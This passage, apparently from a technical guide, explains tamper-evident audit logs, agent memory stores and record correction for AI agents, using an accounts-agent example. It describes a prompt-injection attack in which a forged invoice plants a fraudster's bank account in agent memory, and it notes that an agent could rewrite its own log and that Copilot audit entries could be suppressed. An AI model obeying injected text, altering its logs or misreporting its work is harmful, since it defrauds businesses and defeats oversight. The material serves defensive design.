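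The witness does not need to see any entries, so more parties can do the job. Marlow could be a witness if the wholesaler's harness put the two numbers in every payment notice. Schneier and Kelsey describe a related arrangement in which several logging machines record each other's latest fingerprints in their own logs, so that a forger would have to alter the other machines' logs too. Timestamping services have used printed newspapers as witnesses, reasoning that nobody can recall and reprint every copy.

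A witness protects only the entries that existed when it last received the numbers. If the harness reports at midnight, somebody can rewrite the morning's entries in the afternoon. A dishonest firm could also keep two versions of its log, sending its accountant the latest fingerprint of one and Marlow the latest fingerprint of the other. Each version would pass its own check. Crosby and Wallach therefore have the auditors exchange the values they receive, or have the log's operator publish them in one place where everybody sees the same values.

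### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a chain against the witness's fingerprint, the auditor needs every later entry. This is slow in a large log, and it would show Marlow's auditor the invoices of all the other suppliers. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids both problems by hashing the entries in pairs.

With four entries, the harness first hashes each one. It then hashes the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 together, does the same with 3 and 4, and finally hashes those two results into a single value called the root, which it sends to the witness. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the wholesaler hands over the entry and two fingerprints, one for entry 1 and one for the pair of 3 and 4. The auditor hashes entry 2, combines it with the fingerprint of entry 1, combines the result with the fingerprint of the other pair, and compares the outcome with the witness's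 root. The contents of the other entries never leave the firm. (Somebody could guess a short, predictable entry by hashing candidates until one matched, so a careful design adds random characters to each entry first.)

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so proving that a log of a million entries contains a given one takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach gave a proof size of 3 kilobytes with their tree, compared with 800 megabytes with a hash chain. Their prototype could add 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware handled the digital signatures.

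Their contribution was a tree that can also prove that an old root and a new root belong to the same growing log. Suppose an auditor noted the root when the log had three entries, and it now has seven. The operator sends five fingerprints:

- one for entries 1 and 2 together
- one for entry 3
- one for entry 4
- one for entries 5 and 6 together
- one for entry 7

The auditor can calculate the old root from the fingerprints covering entries 1 to 3, and the new root from all five fingerprints. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions, and the auditor has confirmed this without reading them. An operator who had rewritten entry 2 could not produce five fingerprints that gave both roots.

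The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013. It keeps public logs of the certificates that browsers rely on to recognise websites, so that a site's owner can find out if somebody has issued a certificate in the site's name. In *Auditable logs?*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, Nordberg (2014) identifies Certificate Transparency's trees as those Crosby and Wallach described.

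### Forward integrity

A secret key can partly replace the witness while the logging machine is offline. With each entry, the machine stores a message authentication code, a value that only someone with the key can calculate, so a forger without the key cannot convincingly recalculate the chain. But the machine needs the key to write entries, so anyone who breaks into it could use the key to rewrite the whole log.

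Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the missing property in 1997 and called it forward integrity. A log has it if a key stolen today cannot forge yesterday's entries. Schneier and Kelsey achieve this by changing the key after every entry:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret starting key.
2. For each new entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the latest value.
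3. It hashes the current key to produce the next one and destroys the old key.
4. When the trusted machine later receives the log, it derives all the keys from the starting key and checks the codes.

A hash is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, so an intruder who takes the key for entry 500 can work out the keys for entries 501 onwards, but not the key for 499. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the deletions. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999), the journal version of the work, also claims that the intruder cannot read earlier entries, because each entry is encrypted with a key derived from its authentication key.

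The scheme cannot protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. For an agent, the timing of log entries therefore matters. If the harness records an invoice's text before the model reads it, any instruction planted in the invoice will be in the protected part of the log, even if following it leads to a break-in. A harness that writes its entry only after the model has responded may lose that text, which is the most useful piece of evidence.

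Schneier and Kelsey recommend this scheme only for machines without a fast, reliable and secure connection to the trusted machine. A machine with such a connection can send each entry there as soon as it is written. An accounts agent in an office normally has one, so forward integrity would be more useful for an agent on a laptop that is often offline. The trusted machine can also derive every key, so whoever controls it could forge the log. If the wholesaler runs both machines, the scheme protects the firm against intruders but does not protect Marlow from the firm.

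### Agent Flight Recorder

In September 2026 a design for AI agents combined a hash chain and Merkle trees with a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain and that no single party can rewrite. The blockchain serves as the witness. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, intercept each tool call and record it under eight headings:

- the action that the model proposed, with its arguments
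- the rules that the harness applied to the action and their verdicts
- any human approval, including who gave it and what they were shown
- the command that ran
- the result, such as a changed row or an error
- the documents and earlier tool results that the agent had used, and whether it was working in a test or live system
- the versions of the agent and its tools
- for a delegated task, which agent asked for it and with what authority

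They leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between providers, it may contain private material, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. The Singapore Consensus asks developers to keep the plans that an agent considered and rejected, but an auditor would need another record to see them.

The recorder writes every event in a format that allows only one encoding of any given content. Otherwise, one program might write an amount as 1840 and another as 1840.0, and the hashes would differ even though nothing had changed. The recorder then adds the event to the hash chain. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree, hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's value, and publishes only the resulting hash on the blockchain. The operator stores the event contents elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each event, so it can show an auditor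 three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. If one key covered a whole batch, a court or attacker that obtained it could read everything in that batch.

To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. A plain log revealed none of it. The other versions detected the following shares:

| Type of tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
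|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Produce a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed only changes to the last event, which has no later event to reveal them. None of the versions raised a false alarm. The results mainly confirm that the code works as expected from the mathematics. They also depend on how thorough the forger is. A chain alone cannot detect a forger who recalculates the later fingerprints, so the edits evidently left those fingerprints unchanged. The test in the last row comes closest to this more careful kind of forgery, and only the version with an outside witness detected it.

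The recorder adds little overhead. It took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, against 20.3 for a plain log, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. (The measurements show that the recorder's figures are totals, although the abstract describes them as additions.) Every hundredth event takes around 30 milliseconds because the recorder has to complete and sign the batch. Almost all the events were synthetic, although a replay of 38 events from a real coding agent showed a similar pattern.

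The price of the witness depends on the network and the batch size. With batches of 100, the projected cost of publishing 100,000 events is $6,885 on Ethereum itself but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the agent produces one event a second, up to 100 seconds of activity have no witness at any moment. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds but raise the price on the cheaper network to $22.95. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the amount of computation on a test network and assumed the fees, so real prices will differ.

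They also planted failures in synthetic logs and searched for them. A text search of the plain log for checks on a dangerous command returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. The improvement came from recording events in fixed fields, and the version without a hash chain did equally well. A firm that mainly wants to find its own errors could adopt the fields and leave out the cryptography.

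The blockchain is harder to justify for a firm like the wholesaler. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that parties who can agree on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service. They recommend the blockchain for disputes between parties who have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. They base this on an analysis of who has to trust whom, and did not test the blockchain against the alternatives. Two companies whose agents deal with each other without a prior contract might need it, but Marlow and the wholesaler could agree on an accountant they both trust.

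Even with the full system, the operator can delay publishing a batch, and nobody will notice unless someone is watching. If the operator loses the encrypted contents, the blockchain still proves that a log existed, but nobody can read it.

### halo-record

A much smaller tool relies on the hash chain and lets its users choose the witness. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a news report from August 2026, describes Brian Kuan's free Python package of about 5,300 lines. The package runs inside an agent and adds a line to a file for every tool call, model call, data access and approval. Anyone who receives the file can check it without a key, an account or permission from the company that built the agent.

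Kuan expects the main users to be companies that sell agents. Their customers' security teams ask what an agent did with the customer's data, and the seller often answers with its own unverified logs. A file that the customer can check is better evidence, but a seller could still delete an embarrassing day and recalculate the rest, so Kuan also recommends an outside witness. A witness run by the seller would prove nothing to the customer. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound, and the three Marlow entries are enough to confirm it.

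The witness matters more because the package runs inside the agent. An agent that can run code and reach the log file could delete lines or recalculate the chain, which the separate harness and log described in the last section are meant to prevent. To protect private data, the package stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of a tool call's raw arguments. It finds what to redact by looking for common patterns, so it might miss a bank account number in an unusual format. If the summary leaves out an invoice amount, an auditor who suspects it was £1,480 can check that figure against the hash but cannot read the amount from the record.

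### Missing entries

A hash chain with a good witness is strong evidence that a log is unaltered, meaning that each entry reads as it did when it was written. The auditor also needs the log to be complete, with an entry for every action that should have one, and true, so that each entry describes something that did happen. A hash chain can't show that the log was complete or true to begin with. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry for the chain to protect, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as something their recorder does not attempt.

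A log can lose entries by accident. The log in Jing's separation-of-duties experiment lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of the records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. This kind of loss can occur when two programs write to the same position at the end of a file and the second overwrites the first. Twelve lines were also broken, and the program that read the log skipped broken lines without reporting them.

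Jing's lock makes the programs take turns, and a further command forces each record onto the disk before the next. Losses fell to zero in every test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The percentages lost without the lock may not be typical, but they show how much can go missing from a log that was complete with a single writer. A wholesaler that ran one agent during the trial and eight at the end of the tax year could go from a complete log to one missing a third of its entries.

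A hash chain might not have revealed these losses. If a record disappears before the harness calculates its fingerprint, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. If two writers each link a new entry to the same predecessor, the check fails as if someone had tampered with the log. Agent Flight Recorder avoids the second problem by sending all events through a single writer.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents, had a different kind of gap. The audit log is supposed to record which files Copilot opened for whom, but on 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio noticed that it sometimes summarised a file without this appearing in the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* says he found the flaw by accident while testing a product that relied on the log. He found that a user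 could also cause the omission on purpose, so an employee about to leave for a competitor could read files without the log showing which ones. heise online's *AI assistant* adds that Michael Bargury, the founder of another company, had demonstrated the same fault at a security conference in August 2024.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August 2025. It told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers, and he made the flaw public. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix on 22 August with the kind of request that had caused the fault, and found the files correctly listed in the audit record. The article also reports that, before the fix, the log had an entry for the conversation but the entry lacked the file's name, which is a more exact description than Korman's account of an "empty" log.

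The fix could not restore the missing file names. An older entry without a file name may mean that Copilot opened no file or that the log failed to record it. A hash chain over those entries would have passed every check, because nobody had altered them.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found a similar problem in Microsoft's tool for building agents. In late August and September 2025, the tool did not log four kinds of administrative change, including switching off an agent's detailed activity log and removing the requirement to sign in. Somebody with editing rights could have let people use an agent without signing in and stopped the recording of its conversations, and the administrative log would have shown neither change. Microsoft corrected all four by October. In later tests, Datadog found that two of them were again missing from the log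 some of the time. Microsoft replied in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the fault.

Any firm can copy Datadog's method. Datadog's researchers made the changes themselves, waited 24 hours for the log to catch up, and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events it should contain. The wholesaler could post, amend and delete a test invoice, then check the log for all three actions. Datadog's later results are a reason to repeat the test regularly, since a log can stop recording something it used to record.

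Such tests cover only the actions somebody thinks to try. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running a known recording program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. If every tool call had to pass through that program, an operator could not quietly switch the recording off. They have not built this, and they note that a stolen key or a route around the protected part would still defeat it. For payments, comparing the log with the bank's statement is simpler and catches any payment missing from the log.

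### False entries

An entry can also be wrong from the moment the harness writes it. If the program that reads PDFs had misread the Marlow invoice as £1,480, entry 1 would contain that amount, and the chain would protect the error just as it would protect a correct figure. Crosby and Wallach likewise assume that a malicious sender can insert garbage into a log, and their system guarantees only that nobody can hide or change it later.

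A good design can reduce the number of entries that rely on the agent's own account. Agent Flight Recorder keeps the proposed action, the command that ran and its observable result under separate headings, so an auditor can see when they don't match. In the Marlow case, the invoice amount differs from the amount in the request, which is enough to locate the error between reading and posting.

Approvals need stronger protection than a line of text naming a manager. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that, in live systems, the log entry include the approver's digital signature on the specific action. The auditor can then verify that the manager's key was used to sign the approval of a £1,480 posting to Marlow's account. The signature would be valid even if the manager had not checked the amount against the invoice.

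## Notes and memory that the agent may revise

If an agent's notes contain a false line, the agent will be misled and act on it in every session in which it reads the file. A false log entry also misleads whoever reads it later, but that reader is usually a person with other evidence to compare it with.

Suppose that on 10 March the accounts agent starts a new session, reads Marlow Paper's second invoice and looks up the first for comparison. It finds an invoice for £1,840 and a ledger entry for £1,480. It finds no explanation for the gap, so it guesses and adds a line to its Marlow file: "Invoices include a £360 deposit. Post the amount without it." The swapped digits cost Marlow £360 once, but the note repeats that loss on every later invoice. If Marlow sends one a week, it loses £4,320 on the twelve invoices from 10 March to 26 May. In each of those sessions the agent follows its notes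 correctly, and the log accurately records its actions.

If the notes were append-only, a clerk who discovered the error could only add "There is no deposit" underneath. In the next session, the agent would read both lines and have to work out which one to follow. After a year of new contacts, addresses and account numbers, much of the file would be out of date but still take up space in the context window. Somebody therefore has to be able to change outdated notes, unlike outdated lines in a log, which still show an auditor what happened at the time.

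### Anthropic's memory stores

In Managed Agents, agents can revise their notes, and the service keeps a history of the revisions. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a memory store as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. The agent reads and changes them with its ordinary file tools. When a session starts, the service adds a short description of each store, including its location, to the model's standing instructions. People can also read and correct the documents through a web console or from their own programs.

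When attaching a store to a session, the developer can give the agent read-write access, which is the default, or read-only access. The file system enforces this setting, so a write to a read-only store fails regardless of what the model has read or decided. A session can have up to eight stores, each with its own setting. The wholesaler could put its accounting rules in a read-only store and its supplier files in a read-write one. Anthropic's launch post for the feature, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, gives a similar example, with a read-only store for the whole organisation and a read-write store for each user.

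There is no setting that allows adding but not amending. An agent that may add a line to the Marlow file may also replace the whole file, but the service saves a version of the document at every change. By the account in Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, a technical reference, each version records one change, whether it created, modified or deleted the document, and who made it. Only redaction can alter a version afterwards. The Marlow file might have this history:

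| Version | Date | Operation | Made by | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Created | An agent session | "Charge to packaging. Sends reminders that look like new invoices." |
| 2 | 10 March | Modified | An agent session | The same, plus the line about a £360 deposit |
| 3 | 4 June | Modified | A clerk | The text of version 1 again |

The service has no restore command. To undo the agent's change, the clerk retrieves version 1 and saves its text as the current text, which creates version 3. The agent then stops deducting the deposit, and the auditor can still read the file's spring text in version 2.

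Deleting the file would also add a version, one without any text. The earlier versions would remain because they belong to the store, not the document, and the clerk could use one to recreate the file. However, Anthropic may remove older versions after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of a document that still exists.

When an agent makes a change, the version identifies the session but not the person or program that started it. An auditor who finds version 2 therefore has to open that session's log to learn why the agent believed there was a deposit. Session logs also record the agent's reads of the file, so the auditor can list the sessions in which the agent read the false line.

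### Two writers and one file

Suppose the clerk removes the deposit line at 10:02 on 4 June. An agent session read the file at 10:00 and now has a new contact at Marlow to record. If it adds the contact to its 10:00 copy and saves that copy over the file at 10:03, the deposit line comes back. Neither the clerk nor the agent has done anything unreasonable, and the clerk may believe for weeks that the problem is solved.

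Anthropic offers an optional check against this. A program that updates a document can send the SHA-256 fingerprint of the text it read earlier, and the service applies the update only if the current text still has that fingerprint. In the example, the fingerprint from 10:00 no longer matches at 10:03, so the service rejects the update. The program then reads the corrected file and adds the contact to it. Engineers call this optimistic concurrency because nobody locks the file in advance and the program handles a conflict only if one occurs.

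The guide describes the check for programs that call the service directly, but agents normally use file tools. The launch post states that several agents can work on one store at once without overwriting each other's changes, but does not explain how. The risk of overwriting may be greater when customers run the agent's sandbox on their own machines, because the agent then works on a downloaded copy that another program syncs with the store. A developer can test for overwriting by having two sessions read the same file and then save different changes.

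The check also doesn't test whether the new text is true. On 10 March nobody else was editing the Marlow file, so the false deposit rule would have passed.

### Evidence that memory helps

The case for letting agents write their own notes rests partly on customers' reports. In Anthropic's launch post, the retailer Rakuten credits memory with cutting its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, cost by 27% and delay by 34%. Wisedocs, which uses agents to check documents, reports that verification became 30% faster once the agents could remember common problems. Netflix uses memory to keep corrections people make mid-conversation, so staff do not have to add them to the prompt by hand.

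These figures come from customers the seller chose to quote. The post omits what Rakuten counted as an error, how many errors there were before, and whether anything else changed at the same time. A very large improvement is plausible for a repetitive task with a few frequent mistakes, because one note can prevent the same mistake hundreds of times. A false note can cause a mistake just as often, and none of the customers reports how many errors came from false notes.

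### Injected text that becomes trusted memory

The false deposit rule was an honest error. An attacker could get a similar line into the file on purpose. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that if an agent with read-write access handles untrusted input, a successful prompt injection could write malicious content into the store, and "Later sessions then read that content as trusted memory." Untrusted input includes users' messages, web pages and the results of outside tools. For the accounts agent, the attack could go like this:

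1. A fraudster emails an invoice that looks like one of Marlow's. Small print at the bottom tells automated systems to record a new bank account for the supplier.
2. The agent reads the invoice and copies the account number into its Marlow file.
3. The session ends, and with it the context window that contained the invoice.
4. A week later, a new session processes a real invoice from Marlow. It reads the file and finds a bank account in its own notes, with no sign that the number came from a stranger.

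The model receives the suspicious text in step 2 and may identify the instruction as an attack, but by step 4 only the result remains. The fraudster needs to succeed only once to affect every later session that uses the store, including sessions that receive no hostile text.

Anthropic recommends read-only access for reference material and any other store the agent does not need to change. This would protect the wholesaler's accounting rules but not the supplier files as currently set up, because the agent is supposed to update those. After the attack, the version history shows which session wrote the account number and keeps the earlier text, but by then the clerk may have paid the fraudster.

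The wholesaler could reduce the risk by dividing the supplier file according to how much damage a false line would do. Bank details would go into a store that the agent can read but not change, and a clerk would update it after phoning the supplier. The agent could still revise the expense category and the remark about reminders, where a false line does less damage and is easier to reverse. This applies separation of duties to notes, and it adds little work for the clerk because suppliers rarely change banks.

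A separate store for each supplier would also keep an injected line in one supplier's invoice from affecting other suppliers' notes. A developer can attach stores only at the start of a session, so the harness would have to identify the supplier first, perhaps from the sender's address, and open a new session for each one. A forged invoice in Marlow's name would still reach Marlow's file, so this measure protects bank details less well than the clerk's phone call does.

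### Whether an agent should see its own mistakes

Errors can also spread within a single session. The model reads its earlier steps, including failed ones, before each new step, and developers disagree about whether the harness should keep the failed steps in the model's context.

Yichao Ji, a co-founder of the company behind the general-purpose agent Manus, argues for leaving failed actions in the agent's context. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (July 2025), he recommends an append-only context, in which the harness adds each new step at the end and never edits earlier ones. One reason is that a model is less likely to repeat a failed action if it can see the action and the resulting error message.

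His other reason is cost. Model providers store intermediate calculations for text they have already processed, and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. A change near the beginning forces the provider to reprocess everything after it. Manus reads about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) for each token it writes, so input prices matter a great deal. At the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model cost $0.30 per million stored input tokens and $3 per million new ones. Processing 50,000 tokens of history therefore cost 1.5 cents if the history was unchanged and 15 cents if an edit at the top forced the provider to start again.

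Ji based his advice on experience with the product and published no measurements of how often agents repeat mistakes they can or cannot see. His post also warns that models imitate patterns in their context, so an agent reviewing twenty CVs may start to treat each one like the last, even when it shouldn't. This could work against his advice, because an agent that imitates its earlier steps could also imitate its mistakes.

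Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They were interested in how long a model can carry out a simple task without a mistake. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps that a model has a 50% chance of completing without error is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

Lowering accuracy per step from 99% to 98% halves H, the length of the run, from about 69 steps to about 34. The formula assumes that an early error doesn't affect later steps, but the experiment gave reason to doubt this.

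The task was deliberately easy, requiring no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to be one of execution. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's real history with artificial ones in which a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at a later turn, such as the hundredth. They counted a step as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

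Because the histories were equally long, length alone could not explain a difference in accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Even some very large models that remained almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history did worse when the history contained errors.

The main exception was models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In tests of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the versions with reasoning switched on were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained. Most developers now build agents on models that reason this way, so the finding is more relevant to agents that use small, cheap models or that switch reasoning off to save time.

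The two positions also concern different kinds of mistake. The failures that Ji wants to keep usually come with an error message, so the context shows that the action failed. In the adding task, nothing marked the wrong totals as wrong, so the history looked like a series of acceptable answers. A model would plausibly avoid repeating marked errors and imitate unmarked ones, although neither work compares the two directly.

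The accounts agent makes both marked and unmarked mistakes. If it tries to post to a closed account and the ledger returns "account closed", keeping that reply in the context should stop it from trying again. For the mistaken £1,480 posting, the ledger returned "posted", just as it would for a correct one. An agent that has made several unmarked mistakes like this in a batch of invoices is much closer to the situation in the adding experiment. If the agent or a clerk notices a mistake, adding a plain statement of the error to the context would at least mark it.

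### What rewriting can destroy

An agent that may revise its notes can lose useful information when it rewrites them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. After each step, a model rewrote its entire set of notes to include what it had learned. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

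The rewrite removed more than 99% of the text, and what remained was less useful than having no notes. The example shows that a model can discard sixty steps of learning in one operation that looks like routine maintenance from the outside. A single example doesn't establish how often this happens.

Zhang and colleagues address this by keeping the notes as a list of separate items, each with an identifier and counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful. One copy of the model does the tasks, another examines the results for lessons, and a third turns the lessons into small additions or changes. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so no model rewrites the whole list. The system also removes duplicates periodically. They report average gains of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks over the methods they compared.

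The method depends on reliable feedback about which items helped, as the paper acknowledges. In the Marlow file, for example, the ledger accepts the posting every time the agent subtracts £360. If the system treats "posted" as success, the deposit rule is marked helpful twelve times before Marlow complains. Small updates preserve false items just as well as true ones, so the wholesaler would need a better signal, such as whether the amount posted matches the invoice.

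Anthropic's memory stores support a similar approach. Anthropic advises developers to divide memory into many small, focused files, which limits what one bad rewrite can destroy. For larger reorganisations, a process called dreaming combines scattered notes in a new store and leaves the original unchanged. The developer can compare the two before switching sessions to the new store. If the agent in the AppWorld example had worked this way, the original 18,282 tokens would have been preserved.

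Version histories also allow recovery if somebody notices the loss. The wholesaler could partly automate that detection, because Anthropic records the size of the text in each version. A short program could report any change that removes more than, say, half of a file and block further sessions until a clerk has reviewed the change. This check would have caught the fall from 18,282 tokens to 122, but it would miss a rewrite that drops an important line while keeping the file the same length.

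### The full record and the working view

A harness can keep a record of the agent's mistakes and still hide them from the model. As in Managed Agents, it can edit the copy of the log that goes into the model's context window and leave the log itself unchanged as the full record.

Suppose the accounts agent is halfway through a long batch of invoices. The harness might prepare the view like this:

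| In the full record | In the working view |
|---|---|
| A failed posting, with the reply "account closed" | The same text, so that the agent does not try again |
| The complete text of 14 invoices already posted | "14 invoices posted, ledger numbers 5127 to 5140" |
| The £1,480 posting for Marlow, which a check later found to be wrong | "Entry 5127 is £360 too low. Reported to the clerk." |

This keeps the evidence that Ji considers useful and removes the unmarked error that might lead the agent to make more. If the summary of the 14 invoices omits something, the harness can fetch the original text. In the adding experiment, a harness could have cut everything except the latest total and the dictionary without any loss. With invoices it is harder to know what a later step will need, so being able to fetch the original is more useful.

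The best way to edit the view also changes from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so its engineers made the harness clear the context at intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem in the same harness, and the resets served no purpose. Anthropic therefore left the editing rules to the harness, where engineers can replace them, and required only that the log be lasting and available. The result on self-conditioning could also become outdated, and a firm that had permanently deleted the records of its agents' errors because of it could not recover them.

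Editing the view costs money, because the text from the edit onward loses the discount for unchanged text. By Ji's figures, new input costs ten times as much as stored input. Editing once every fifty steps, rather than after every step, would incur this cost rarely and still keep the view short.

The split also means that the session log alone may not show the auditor what the model could see when it made a decision. For example, the log may show that the agent read the full text of an invoice at 10:01, while the view at 10:40 contained only a one-line summary. To judge the agent's decision at 10:40, the auditor needs to know what that view contained, so the harness should record each edited view, or the exact rule that produced it. An agent that works from a view without its failed steps may also mistakenly tell the user in its closing message that everything went smoothly. The harness can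 prevent this by adding a count of errors from the full log.

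## Correcting a mistaken record without erasing the mistake

An agent can revise its notes to avoid repeating an error, but this doesn't correct the entries it has already posted. Suppose Delray Labels, an American supplier that bills the wholesaler in dollars, sends an invoice for $1,450 on 30 April. The accounts agent adds a zero and posts $14,500 as entry 6204. That evening the finance manager prints the month-end report, which lists the wholesaler's debt to Delray as $14,500. On 1 May the agent compares the previous day's postings with the invoices and finds the error.

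### Three ways to correct one posting

Before any correction, the ledger has one line for Delray, "30 April, entry 6204, $14,500". The agent could overwrite the amount. It could make a versioned edit, which changes the amount but keeps the earlier text in the entry's history, much as Anthropic's memory stores do with notes. Or it could leave the line unchanged and post two correcting entries, one to cancel it and one with the right amount.

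| Method | What a reader of the ledger sees afterwards | Who can explain the $14,500 in the April report |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Entry 6204: $1,450 | Only someone who finds the posting in the agent's log or an old backup |
| Versioned edit | Entry 6204: $1,450, with $14,500 in its history | Anyone who can open the history and thinks of doing so |
| Correcting entries | Entry 6204: $14,500; entry 6231: −$14,500, cancels 6204; entry 6232: $1,450, replaces 6204 | Anyone who reads the ledger |

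All three give the same balance, because 14,500 − 14,500 + 1,450 = 1,450. The difference matters to the finance manager, whose printed report shows one figure and whose screen shows another. After an overwrite, the manager might reasonably suspect the reporting program and spend a morning looking for a fault in it.

With two correcting entries, a reader can match the −$14,500 to entry 6204 and the $1,450 to Delray's invoice. A single entry of −$13,050 would also correct the balance, but nobody could match that amount to a document.

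Correcting entries make the ledger longer and easier to misread. Anyone who searches for the year's largest invoices will find one for $14,500 that never existed. An agent that looks up entry 6204 by its number may miss the entry that cancels it. The accounting software should therefore display the cancellation next to the original. It can find the cancellation through the reference in entry 6231, without changing entry 6204.

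The date of the correction also matters. If both new lines take effect on 1 May, April's costs stay $13,050 too high and May's are $13,050 too low. If they carry only the date 30 April, April's costs are right, but a reader can't tell that the correction came after the report. Software can avoid the problem by storing two dates for each entry, the day it takes effect and the day it was recorded. The finance manager can then look up April's figure as it stood on 30 April ($14,500) or as it stood a day later ($1,450).

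### After the payment

Suppose the firm paid Delray $14,500 on the morning of 1 May, an hour before the agent found the error. The correcting entries are still right, because the invoice was for $1,450 whatever the firm paid. The ledger then has a bill of $1,450 and a payment of $14,500, so Delray owes the firm $13,050. A ledger entry can't recover that money, so Delray has to refund it or deduct it from later bills.

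An agent told to undo the mistake might also reverse the entry for the payment. That would be a false correction, because the payment did happen. The reversal would contradict the bank statement and remove the firm's claim on Delray from its books. A correcting entry should cancel only a line that was false when the agent wrote it, not one that accurately records something regrettable.

It would help an agent to know in advance which actions it can reverse. *NaSh* (2025), a paper about a command line operated by a language model, proposes that each call to an outside service return an "undo context" containing the information needed to reverse the call and any time limit for doing so. When one service calls others, it would combine their limits, for example by passing on the earliest deadline. If the ledger accepted reversals for 30 days but the bank recalled transfers only until 5 p.m.,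 the agent would learn that it had until 5 p.m. to reverse the whole payment. According to the paper, some services will probably reverse an action without refunding its price, and others will offer no undo. The proposal is for future services, and an agent today usually has to rely on documentation.

### Rules in older professions

Even when bookkeepers wrote in ink, they had good reason to correct a mistake with a reversing entry, which repeats the original entry with the opposite sign. A scratched-out figure looks the same whether a clerk was fixing a slip or hiding a theft. With a reversing entry, an honest clerk could correct the books without appearing to tamper with them.

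Clinicians follow a similar practice. In a paper chart, they draw a single line through an error, leaving the words legible, then sign and date the change. In an electronic chart, they can keep the signed original and attach an addendum with its own date and author. A nurse may have given a dose based on the original, and anyone reviewing the treatment needs to know what the nurse read. An addendum can't cancel a sentence the way an opposite entry cancels an amount, so it works only if readers notice it. A complete chart is still dangerous if it displays "penicillin allergy: none" on its first page and the correction on its ninth.

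A 1997 US Food and Drug Administration rule, 21 CFR 11.10(e), covers electronic records that companies keep under the agency's regulations. It requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail showing when operators create, modify or delete records. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record. A plain overwrite violates this rule, but a versioned edit can satisfy it because the earlier value stays available.

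All these practices assume that people will rely on a record before anyone finds the error in it. This is at least as likely with an agent's records, because an agent can post hundreds of entries before a person reads the first one.

### Rollback in STRATUS

Engineers often repair a system by rollback, which returns it to an earlier saved state. If the wholesaler restored its ledger from a backup made on the morning of 30 April, it would remove the $14,500 but also every other supplier's posting since then. A more selective rollback reverses only one actor's changes.

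Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built selective rollback into a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services. Two of its agents, which detect and diagnose faults, can only read. A third makes repairs and a fourth undoes them. A repair runs like this:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, during which no other agent may write.
3. It measures how severe the fault is now. Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines, and a total crash counts as infinite.
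4. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, severity starts at 15, rises to 22 while the service is down for a software upgrade, and ends at 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. When an upgrade to a faulty version raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, the undo agent returns the service to 15. Because every repair either ends no worse than it began or is undone, severity between repairs can never exceed its starting level.

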